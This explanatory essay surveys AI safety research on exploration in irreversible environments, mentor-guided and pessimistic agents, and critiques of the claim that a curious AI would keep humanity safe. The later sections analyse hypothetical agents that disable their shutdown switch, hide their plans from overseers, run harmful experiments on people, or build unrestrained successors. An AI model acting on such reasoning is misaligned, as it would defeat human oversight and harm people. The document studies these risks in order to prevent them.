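Wyeth and Hutter have recently returned to the idea of a general agent that accepts a goal from outside. In their version of AIXI, the user specifies a utility function over histories, so the user must also specify how to infer the presence of diamonds from camera images.

A general agent may also be much better at some goals than at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that receive a goal $\psi$ and try to maximise the probability of reaching it. A uniform guarantee would require

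$$P(\text{reach }\psi\mid\pi)\ge(1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P(\text{reach }\psi\mid\pi')$$

for every goal, with the same permitted failure rate $\delta$. The paper proves that no agent can maintain a non-trivial guarantee of this kind over a universal set of goals. Long goals give a sense of the difficulty, although this is not the paper's proof. If an agent is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete each stage of a task, and the stages are independent, it is 37% as likely to complete a hundred stages and 0.004% as likely to complete a thousand. A designer who has checked an agent on one set of goals therefore can't assume that it will do nearly as well on whatever goal the next user enters.

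Users also can't list the value of every outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the problem of extending known values to new outcomes the value generalisation problem. Existing methods infer what people value by treating their actions as attempts to achieve something, given what they believe. The paper proposes to explain values in the same way, as means to more basic values. For example, someone who carries an umbrella may value it only for staying dry. An agent that understood this could predict that the person would also value a raincoat, and would have no use for an umbrella indoors. An agent that had learned only that umbrellas are good might collect far more of them than the person could use.

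## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can pursue the right goal and still do permanent damage while learning to reach it. Asymptotically optimal agents such as Inq eventually perform as well as possible from wherever they are, but only because they keep exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues study agents that are guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, they prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

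### Why the agent tries everything

The assumption, called No Heaven, requires that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The environment may still give the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an environment that endlessly repeats nine rewards of 1 followed by a 0 satisfies the assumption, because the value never exceeds about 0.94.

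The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose an agent can always reach a red button, its value never rises above 0.9, and it presses the button three times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth press, after which every reward is 1.

1. The second environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
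2. The agent never presses a fourth time, so it would have the same experiences in both environments, and its value in the second would also stay at or below 0.9.
3. In the second environment, pressing once more is worth 1, so the agent falls short of the best value by at least 0.1 at every step for ever.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent can't fall short like this, so the agent can't have stopped after three presses.

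The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses. However many times the button has done nothing, the next press might bring reward forever, so the agent presses it infinitely often.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans by induction. If the agent carries out the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined jackpot, so it must sometimes take the fifth step. The lemma covers every computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program can recognise.

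To get from the lemma to the theorem, suppose the agent keeps meeting situations in which some plan would destroy it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, it carries out that plan again and again, so its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0. If each attempt carries a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is 0.7%.

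One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out.

### What losing access means

An event becomes inaccessible when, after some time, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. For example, someone may lock the agent up or put a fence along the cliff. The danger may also shrink with repeated attempts. If the risk of a fatal fall is 1/4 on the first attempt and halves with each further one, the risks add up to 1/2, so the agent has at least an even chance of surviving infinitely many attempts.

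"Incapacitated" is therefore an interpretation of the mathematics. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. They argue, however, that an agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it had no means of destroying itself, and note that mental hospitals regard even a pen as dangerous. But the theorem also allows a safe outcome in which a designer closes every route to one particular danger before the agent can take it, and leaves the agent's other abilities intact.

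The theorem also includes no time bound, so a machine with a limited lifetime might never explore a particular danger, but it might never reach optimal performance either.

For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker version: either the agent causes the event, or opportunities to cause it stop making up a positive fraction of all steps. Opportunities only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would be too rare to count. However, the agents researchers have proposed, including BayesExp and Inq, try everything even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

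This is consistent with the finding that information-seeking agents avoid traps they foresee. They only leave such traps until last, and they can't postpone a trap they don't recognise. Inq has even less reason to wait, because its shortest expeditions last a single step. The value of a one-step expedition includes what the agent would learn by falling into a trap, but omits what being trapped would stop it from learning later.

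### Why the problem is easy to overlook

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from any mistake and loses only time. Computer games meet this assumption by restarting. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a standard deep reinforcement learner makes about a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff and dying.

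An algorithm designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophes. Other simplifying assumptions are often harmless. Cohen and colleagues give the example of algorithms designed for normally distributed noise, which often do only slightly worse when the noise follows another distribution.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a common version of regret that compares the learner in each episode with the best policy starting from wherever the learner's earlier behaviour has left it. Like asymptotic optimality, this measure therefore ignores traps the learner has already entered.

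### Harm to others

The theorem applies to any event, including one that hurts people and leaves the agent unharmed. For example, an agent will eventually start a fire unless it stops getting chances to. This holds even if the agent doesn't want a fire or think one is likely to bring reward, as long as it can't rule out a computable world in which the next fire brings maximum reward forever. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a hypothetical, highly capable system that sets off the world's nuclear weapons "in a burst of curiosity" late in its training.

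The agent may destroy itself before it harms anyone, since a destroyed agent loses access to every other event. But the theorem doesn't specify the order of events, so people would be relying on luck. A reward-seeking agent also has some reason to put off its own destruction, which would end its rewards, whereas harming others may not reduce them.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from the results of any likely mistake, such as a broken arm, until the child knows enough to judge which risks are too dangerous to investigate. The researchers suggest that artificial agents may need something similar.

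### Handing exploration to a mentor

A supervisor can protect a learner by blocking dangerous actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network on human examples of catastrophic actions and let it override the learner. The network prevented every catastrophe in simple settings, but only some in more complex ones. Blocking works only if the supervisor recognises the danger, whereas a mentor who chooses the actions needs only to know something safe to do.

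Cohen and colleagues use such a mentor in Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own initiative. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, and to explore it lets the mentor choose. The probability that it defers to the mentor at step $t$ is

$$p_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from putting the mentor in charge for $m$ steps. This includes information about how the mentor behaves as well as about the world. The formula closely resembles Inq's. But Inq calculates what it could learn from the most informative plan, however dangerous, while Mentee calculates what it could learn by watching the mentor.

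Cohen and colleagues prove two results that hold with probability 1, given a bounded horizon and a finite-entropy prior that includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. First, Mentee's chance of deferring tends to 0, for the same reason that Inq's chance of exploring does. Second, Mentee's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the mentor's value, or exceeds it, because Mentee learns to predict what following the mentor would bring and would detect if its own plans were worse. In exchange, Mentee gives up asymptotic optimality, since it may never find large rewards in places the mentor never goes.

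Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs on a 10 × 10 grid in which each tile was a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The dispenser worked as in the earlier experiments and was at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps, although they initially assigned each tile a 25% probability of being a trap.

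The comparison favours Mentee, because no other learner had help from someone who knew where the traps were. It shows that an agent can use such knowledge with little supervision, but not that Mentee explores better than the others when all have the same information. Cohen and colleagues also stress that Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts on its own, it can still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and cause a disaster.

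In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), BoMAI, the agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward in its current episode, explores by putting a human mentor in charge of whole episodes. It does this with a probability $p$ proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. As with Inq, the finite amount of information to gain limits exploration. The sum of $p^2$ over all episodes has a finite expected value, so the expected number of mentor-led episodes grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. If that expected value is 4, for example, the mentor leads at most 2,000 of the first million episodes on average.

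BoMAI also eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor. Its designers expect it to do far better than any human, because it would learn everything it could from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

### Agents that expect the worst

To make an agent cautious when it acts on its own as well, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* changes how the agent evaluates plans. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

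$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta_t}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5. An untried action is worth 0.8 under a model with weight 0.9 and 0 under a model with weight 0.06. An ordinary Bayesian agent tries the new action because its expected value is at least 0.72. A pessimist with $\beta=0.85$ also tries it, because it considers only the first model. A pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ considers both models and stays with the familiar action, because the new one is worth 0 in the worst case.

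A pessimist would hardly ever explore, so this agent has a mentor too. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is 0. As with Mentee, the chance of deferring tends to 0 and the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

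The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of a doomsday copy, which matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can change the relative weights of the two environments until $E$ happens. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, causing $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

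The Try Everything Lemma uses the opposite of the doomsday copy, a copy that gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that must perform well in every possible world has reason to try unprecedented acts, while one that plans for the worst has reason to avoid them.

The designer doesn't have to define $E$, or even think of it, but must choose a $\beta$ high enough to cover it. If $c_E$ is one in a million and $w(\mu)$ is 0.5, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta\ge0.999999995$. A universal prior would give the true environment far less weight than 0.5, so Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act for a long time, until the agent's observations raise that weight.

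The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter offer a practical algorithm only for very small sets of models.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar caution with ordinary Bayesian averaging. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$. After long experience of rewards above 0, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. If $p$ is the probability it gives to receiving $-L$ for ever from now on, that value is at most

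$$(1-p)\times1+p\times(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p,$$

so it hands over by the time $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

Unprecedented events raise $p$ because the agent's universal prior includes programs that behave normally until some event $E$ occurs and then give $-L$ for ever. The shorter the description of $E$, the more weight such a program has. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does if

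$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant.

Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles both the $L$ needed for this protection and the proven limit on how many steps the agent may hand over for safety. With $L=999$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment of weight $2^{-1000}$, that limit is about 69 million steps. Yet $L=999$ covers only events with descriptions shorter than ten bits, even if $C$ is zero, and a useful description of a catastrophe would be far longer.

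The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, so that it can learn from several. Its total regret relative to the best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved no rate for the 2020 pessimist. But the handovers become less frequent very slowly. With the schedule used in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

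Ebtekar and Cohen list further limitations. The agent isn't computable. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it avoids even simple-to-describe successes that its mentors could never achieve. Finally, it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Learning when to ask

All these designs rely on a mentor, and a simple example from Kosoy shows why some outside knowledge is necessary. In one environment, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. If a learner doesn't know which environment it is in, then in at least one of them its first move has at least an even chance of leaving it with a reward of 0 forever.

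Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might have taken that action in the same state. For a sufficiently patient agent, making the horizon 100 times longer roughly triples the bound on the number of delegations and cuts the bound on average regret to about a third. The result covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, but a real machine may never see exactly the same situation twice.

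Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. They measure success by the probability of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, since an agent with a low average risk can still be almost certain to cause one eventually. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, the agent's total added risk and its rate of asking both tend to 0 as $T$ grows.

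The agent decides when to ask by measuring how far the current situation is from earlier ones in which the mentor showed it what to do. This relies on local generalisation, the assumption that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The assumption can fail if the description of a situation leaves out what matters. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray may look almost the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a description that distinguished them.

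Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds where one choice determines which situations come next. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap can't score well by making the best of it. Regret and requests for help both grow more slowly than $T$, but only just. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, both bounds grow roughly as

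$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constants, this comes to about 32,000 requests in a million steps for $n=1$, 530,000 for $n=10$, and 770,000 for the simulated walking robot with 26 numbers. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is still a major open problem.

### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain at any step. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Otherwise, the agent follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation.

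Many standard algorithms for multi-armed bandits begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, even a cautious learner cannot guarantee that its regret per step tends to 0. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows harm. It can learn this way because harm builds up gradually. Where harm is sudden, as at a cliff edge, the method would need a description that made the last safe step look very different from the first fatal one.

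Caution can also hurt performance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that assigns no probability to whether its world is safe or contains traps. When only 1% of worlds were risky, this agent had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents because it kept guarding against a danger that was usually absent.

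## Would a knowledge-seeking agent be safe for people?

A curious agent can harm people by accident as it explores. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity would protect people instead, because an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find them interesting and preserve them. His company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has made understanding the universe its mission.

### The claim that humanity is interesting

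The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's 2023 version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk wanted an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to follow a moral rule could easily flip to the opposite rule. Alexander doubts that such flips are common, and points out that a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

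Musk gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. It would also want to know where humanity is going. He called Mars "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks, and said Earth is more interesting. He said these were only probabilities. He doesn't expect people to control machines far more intelligent than they are, and curiosity is the best goal he can think of for such machines.

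Musk returned to the subject in October 2026 on a new podcast by his biographer, Walter Isaacson. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) announced the podcast shortly before its premiere. According to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk said that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what it becomes.

For this to keep people safe, five things have to be true:

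1. Developers can make curiosity an AI's final goal.
2. People are more informative than anything the AI could put in their place.
3. The AI learns most about people by leaving them free and well.
4. People stay informative for as long as the AI exists.
5. Nothing else the AI needs for learning conflicts with what people need.

### Truth-seeking, honesty and information-seeking

Musk talks about truth-seeking and curiosity interchangeably, and his advice not to make an AI lie adds honesty as a third aim. An agent can have any one of these aims without the other two.

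| Aim | What counts as success | An unwelcome way to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Beliefs that match the world | Make the world simpler |
| Honesty | Statements that match beliefs | Announce a harmful plan and carry it out |
| Information-seeking | Evidence that changes beliefs | Run harmful experiments |

Suppose that each day a village does one of 1,024 equally likely things, depending on facts about the villagers that an agent doesn't know. The agent then has 10 bits of uncertainty about what the village will do tomorrow. If the agent aims to minimize its uncertainty, it does best by destroying the village, since an empty field is easy to predict, but if it aims to gain information, it should watch the village and gain the 10 bits.

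Some criticisms of Musk apply only to the first kind of agent, which seeks accurate beliefs. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". This is a good objection to that kind of agent, but an information-seeker would learn nothing about humanity's future by preventing it. Musk's argument is therefore strongest when "curious" means information-seeking.

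Accurate beliefs don't make an agent honest or kind. A swindler, for example, needs accurate beliefs about the victim. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while working for terrible governments. Musk replied that people stuck in a system needn't believe in it, and that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. But Patel observed that an AI could design a working rocket engine and still lie about what it had done.

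Musk's main example of the danger of dishonesty is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep its nature secret from them, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. Musk draws the lesson that nobody should make an AI lie. TheZvi thinks the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Letting HAL tell the truth would have resolved its conflict, but it wouldn't help with a machine whose single, openly stated goal is harmful.

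### Can developers make an AI curious?

Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers Maya cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. Its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters.

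Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, cite Grok as evidence. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Elon Musk complained that it was too eager to please. The episode shows that an instruction to follow the evidence can produce very different behavior. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because xAI was adjusting a chatbot's instructions, not training a system to value information for its own sake.

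A designer could avoid part of this problem by writing the formula for expected information gain into an agent that plans with an explicit model, as Aslanides did in his mazes. Few proposed goals have such an exact definition. But the formula measures information in bits, whatever the subject, while people find some subjects more interesting than others. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* gives the example of a child who loves dinosaurs and is bored by history homework. Most people would also rather hear gossip than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. An AI with human curiosity would need to share such preferences, and the post argues that specifying them is as hard as specifying human values in general. Somebody would also have to choose whose curiosity the AI should have, which is the question Musk wanted to avoid.

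Developers also can't count on a capable AI becoming curious by itself. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any capable AI must investigate things, but they argue that it could do so by estimating how useful the information would be. It might learn from past discoveries that odd patches of ground are occasionally worth digging up, and dig whenever that took little effort, without valuing the answer for itself. They add that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with such a calculation. That seems likely only if the drive competes with other goals. An AI whose sole final goal was information would have the same reason to keep that goal as Everitt and colleagues' realistic chess program has to keep caring about chess.

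### People and their possible replacements

Musk compares people with rocks, but an AI that maximises information would compare them with everything it could build from the same matter. Patel made this objection in the interview, saying people may be less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free up material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical, and would destroy all the information associated with humanity.

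This is his best argument, but it relies on the robots being identical. TheZvi asks why the AI wouldn't just make them different. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human (*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*).

A defender could borrow Orseau's point that an agent can't surprise itself with what it already knows. The agent knows the design of any mind it creates, but people evolved over billions of years outside its control, so they carry evidence about the world that no invention can. However, only an agent with unlimited computing power knows in advance what its own designs will do. A real machine could learn a great deal by building strange minds and running them. It could also keep the evidence without keeping the people. Yudkowsky and Soares mention preserved brains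 and a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged.

How interesting people are to the agent also depends on the measure it uses. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.7. An entropy-seeking agent gets 0.88 bits from watching that choice and 1 bit from watching a fair coin toss, so it prefers the coin. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a similar flaw and rank something people would find very dull above people themselves. He also wonders whether the least predictable thing about people might be their fingerprints, in which case the AI might grow fingers in vats.

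Musk often points out that people haven't exterminated chimpanzees and have even set aside reserves for them. In the Isaacson interview, he used the comparison to explain why a superintelligence might not bother to rule people. TMTPost reports him as saying that it probably wouldn't care about us at all, while in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says it may simply not care about ruling. If TMTPost's version is right, the comparison contradicts the claim that the AI would be fascinated by people. Whichever version is right, chimpanzees are safe only where nobody wants their forest for something else.

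### Experiments on people

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent considers two theories of human nature equally likely. In a famine, people share food with probability 0.9 according to one theory and 0.1 according to the other, but both predict the same behaviour in ordinary times. By the formula for information gain, observing whether one person shares food in a famine yields 0.53 bits about which theory is right, while watching a well-fed town yields 0 bits. If no other action is more informative, the agent causes a famine, because its utility doesn't include suffering.

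A knowledge-seeking agent would have some reason to delay drastic experiments on people, because there is only one undisturbed human society and such an experiment would spoil it as a source of evidence. But a patient agent would still run the irreversible experiments, leaving them until last, as it does with the pit. It could also leave one country alone for comparison and experiment on the rest.

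An AI with more human-like curiosity might be no safer. According to *maximal curiousity is not useful*, people's fiction suggests that they find conflict more interesting than harmony. An AI that shared this taste might preserve poverty and disease to see how people cope. It might also stop ageing for a few people and study the resulting elite.

Experiments with curious systems provide only hints about safety, because they took place in games, simulations and laboratories without people to protect. Pathak and colleagues' bonus drew a robot arm to unfamiliar objects, and Burda and colleagues' bonus drew a game-playing agent to a deadly skull. Neither bonus included a penalty for disturbing or breaking things. A designer could add one, but people's safety would then depend on the penalty and not on the curiosity.

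Musk has since suggested, according to Huxiu's summary of a December 2026 interview, that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. This goal would rule out most of the experiments above, whether or not people are interesting. Someone would also have to define freedom and decide whose freedom takes priority when two people's conflict.

### When people stop being interesting

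The entropy of an agent's prior limits the total information it can expect to gain, and the same reasoning applies to any single subject. Let $X$ stand for the answers to all the agent's questions about people, and let $p(x)$ be the probability it initially gives to each possible set of answers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total information gained about }X]\;\le\;\mathrm{Ent}(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

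This holds even if there is no limit to what the agent can learn about the rest of the universe.

The agent will usually lose interest well before it reaches this limit. Suppose people hold 1,000 bits of information, each day of study reveals 1% of what is left, and another subject offers a steady 2 bits a day. The first day of studying people yields 10 bits. After 161 days the yield drops below 2 bits, and the agent turns to the other subject, having learned about 800 bits. If the two subjects need the same land or energy, the agent's interest in people no longer protects them.

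Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, expects interest to fade in this way but isn't worried by it. He told The Hindu, in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs will be extremely interested in people until they understand life and civilisation, and will later be more interested in one another. He makes the same prediction in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, because he thinks anyone loses interest in what they already understand. A summary of a later interview on Voicerank adds that he expects AI scientists to want to protect life because they came from it.

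Schmidhuber's optimism depends more on AIs living far from people than on their curiosity. He expects them to leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He compares people to frogs, which survive alongside a much more intelligent species, but concedes that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

People may never run out of new things to do, but whether that keeps them informative depends on what the agent counts as knowledge. To an information-seeker, people would remain informative only while their behaviour kept revealing something it didn't know about them or their world. Once it knows that a person chooses tea with probability 0.7, for example, it learns nothing more from each morning's choice.

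### Resources and shutdown

An agent can't learn anything after someone switches it off. Suppose an information-seeker has 1,000 bits to learn at a rate of one a day, and its operators plan to shut it down after 100 days. Disabling the switch would take ten days, during which it would learn nothing. It would learn only 100 bits if it accepted the shutdown, but would eventually learn all 1,000 if it disabled the switch. A patient agent therefore has the same reason to resist shutdown as a reward-maximiser, and a reason to hide its plans from anyone who might stop it. Only an agent with almost nothing left to learn would lose little by accepting shutdown.

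Gaining knowledge also requires telescopes, laboratories, computers and energy. The amount needed can grow very quickly, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. Each extra bit of precision about an unknown quantity takes about four times as much data, and ten extra bits take about a million times as much. Alexander jokes that a curious AI would take the Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator. Since the agent values only information, even a tiny gain in information would justify using more resources.

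The same arithmetic supports Musk and Schmidhuber's best reply. If Earth receives a billionth of the available sunlight, taking that sunlight would increase the agent's data by a billionth, which would give it less than a billionth of a bit about each quantity it is measuring. An agent studying a thousand quantities would gain less than a millionth of a bit, so it would leave people alone if it expected to learn even that much from them.

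This reply works only for an agent that has already spread through the solar system. At first, Earth is all the agent has, so it can't leave Earth's resources to people without slowing itself down. People can also interfere. If the agent has 1,000 bits left to learn and people have a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it, its expected loss is 0.001 bits, over a thousand times more than it would gain from their sunlight. It could remove that risk by killing people, or by keeping some of them where they couldn't interfere. The second option preserves humanity as a subject of study, and the argument from interest may support nothing more than that. TheZvi complains that Musk never explains why his plan would overcome these pressures towards power and self-preservation.

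Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If curiosity is the AI's own goal, nobody can reverse the decision to make it curious. He agrees with Musk that building one culture's morality into an AI would be a mistake, and worries that doing so could prevent moral progress. But he thinks developers should first learn to make AIs follow instructions at all.

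### Understanding without wanting anything

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would understand the world without having goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, as in the Bayesian mixture that AIXI and the knowledge-seekers use to predict. Scientist AI leaves out the next step, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. It is meant to have accurate beliefs and report them honestly without choosing what to observe, so it would have no reason to cause a famine in order to learn from it.

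Bengio and colleagues want it to help human researchers and to act as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. But small risks add up. With a limit of 0.1% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.09% risk, has a 59% chance of causing a disaster.

A second difficulty is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose that announcing a 99% chance of a bank run makes depositors panic, so that a run follows 99% of the time, and that after a 20% forecast a run follows 20% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty and the second leaves 0.72. If training rewarded the system for how well its announced forecasts turned out, it could learn to favour the forecast that causes the run, a milder case of destroying the village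 to make it predictable. Asking the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast removes that incentive, as long as training also scores it on that question.

People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. The temptation to do this would be strong even in science, where progress depends on choosing good experiments. If researchers ask which experiment has the highest expected information gain and always run it, they and the machine together form an information-seeking agent. The researchers can still refuse to run an experiment, but they keep that power only while they understand what each one would do.
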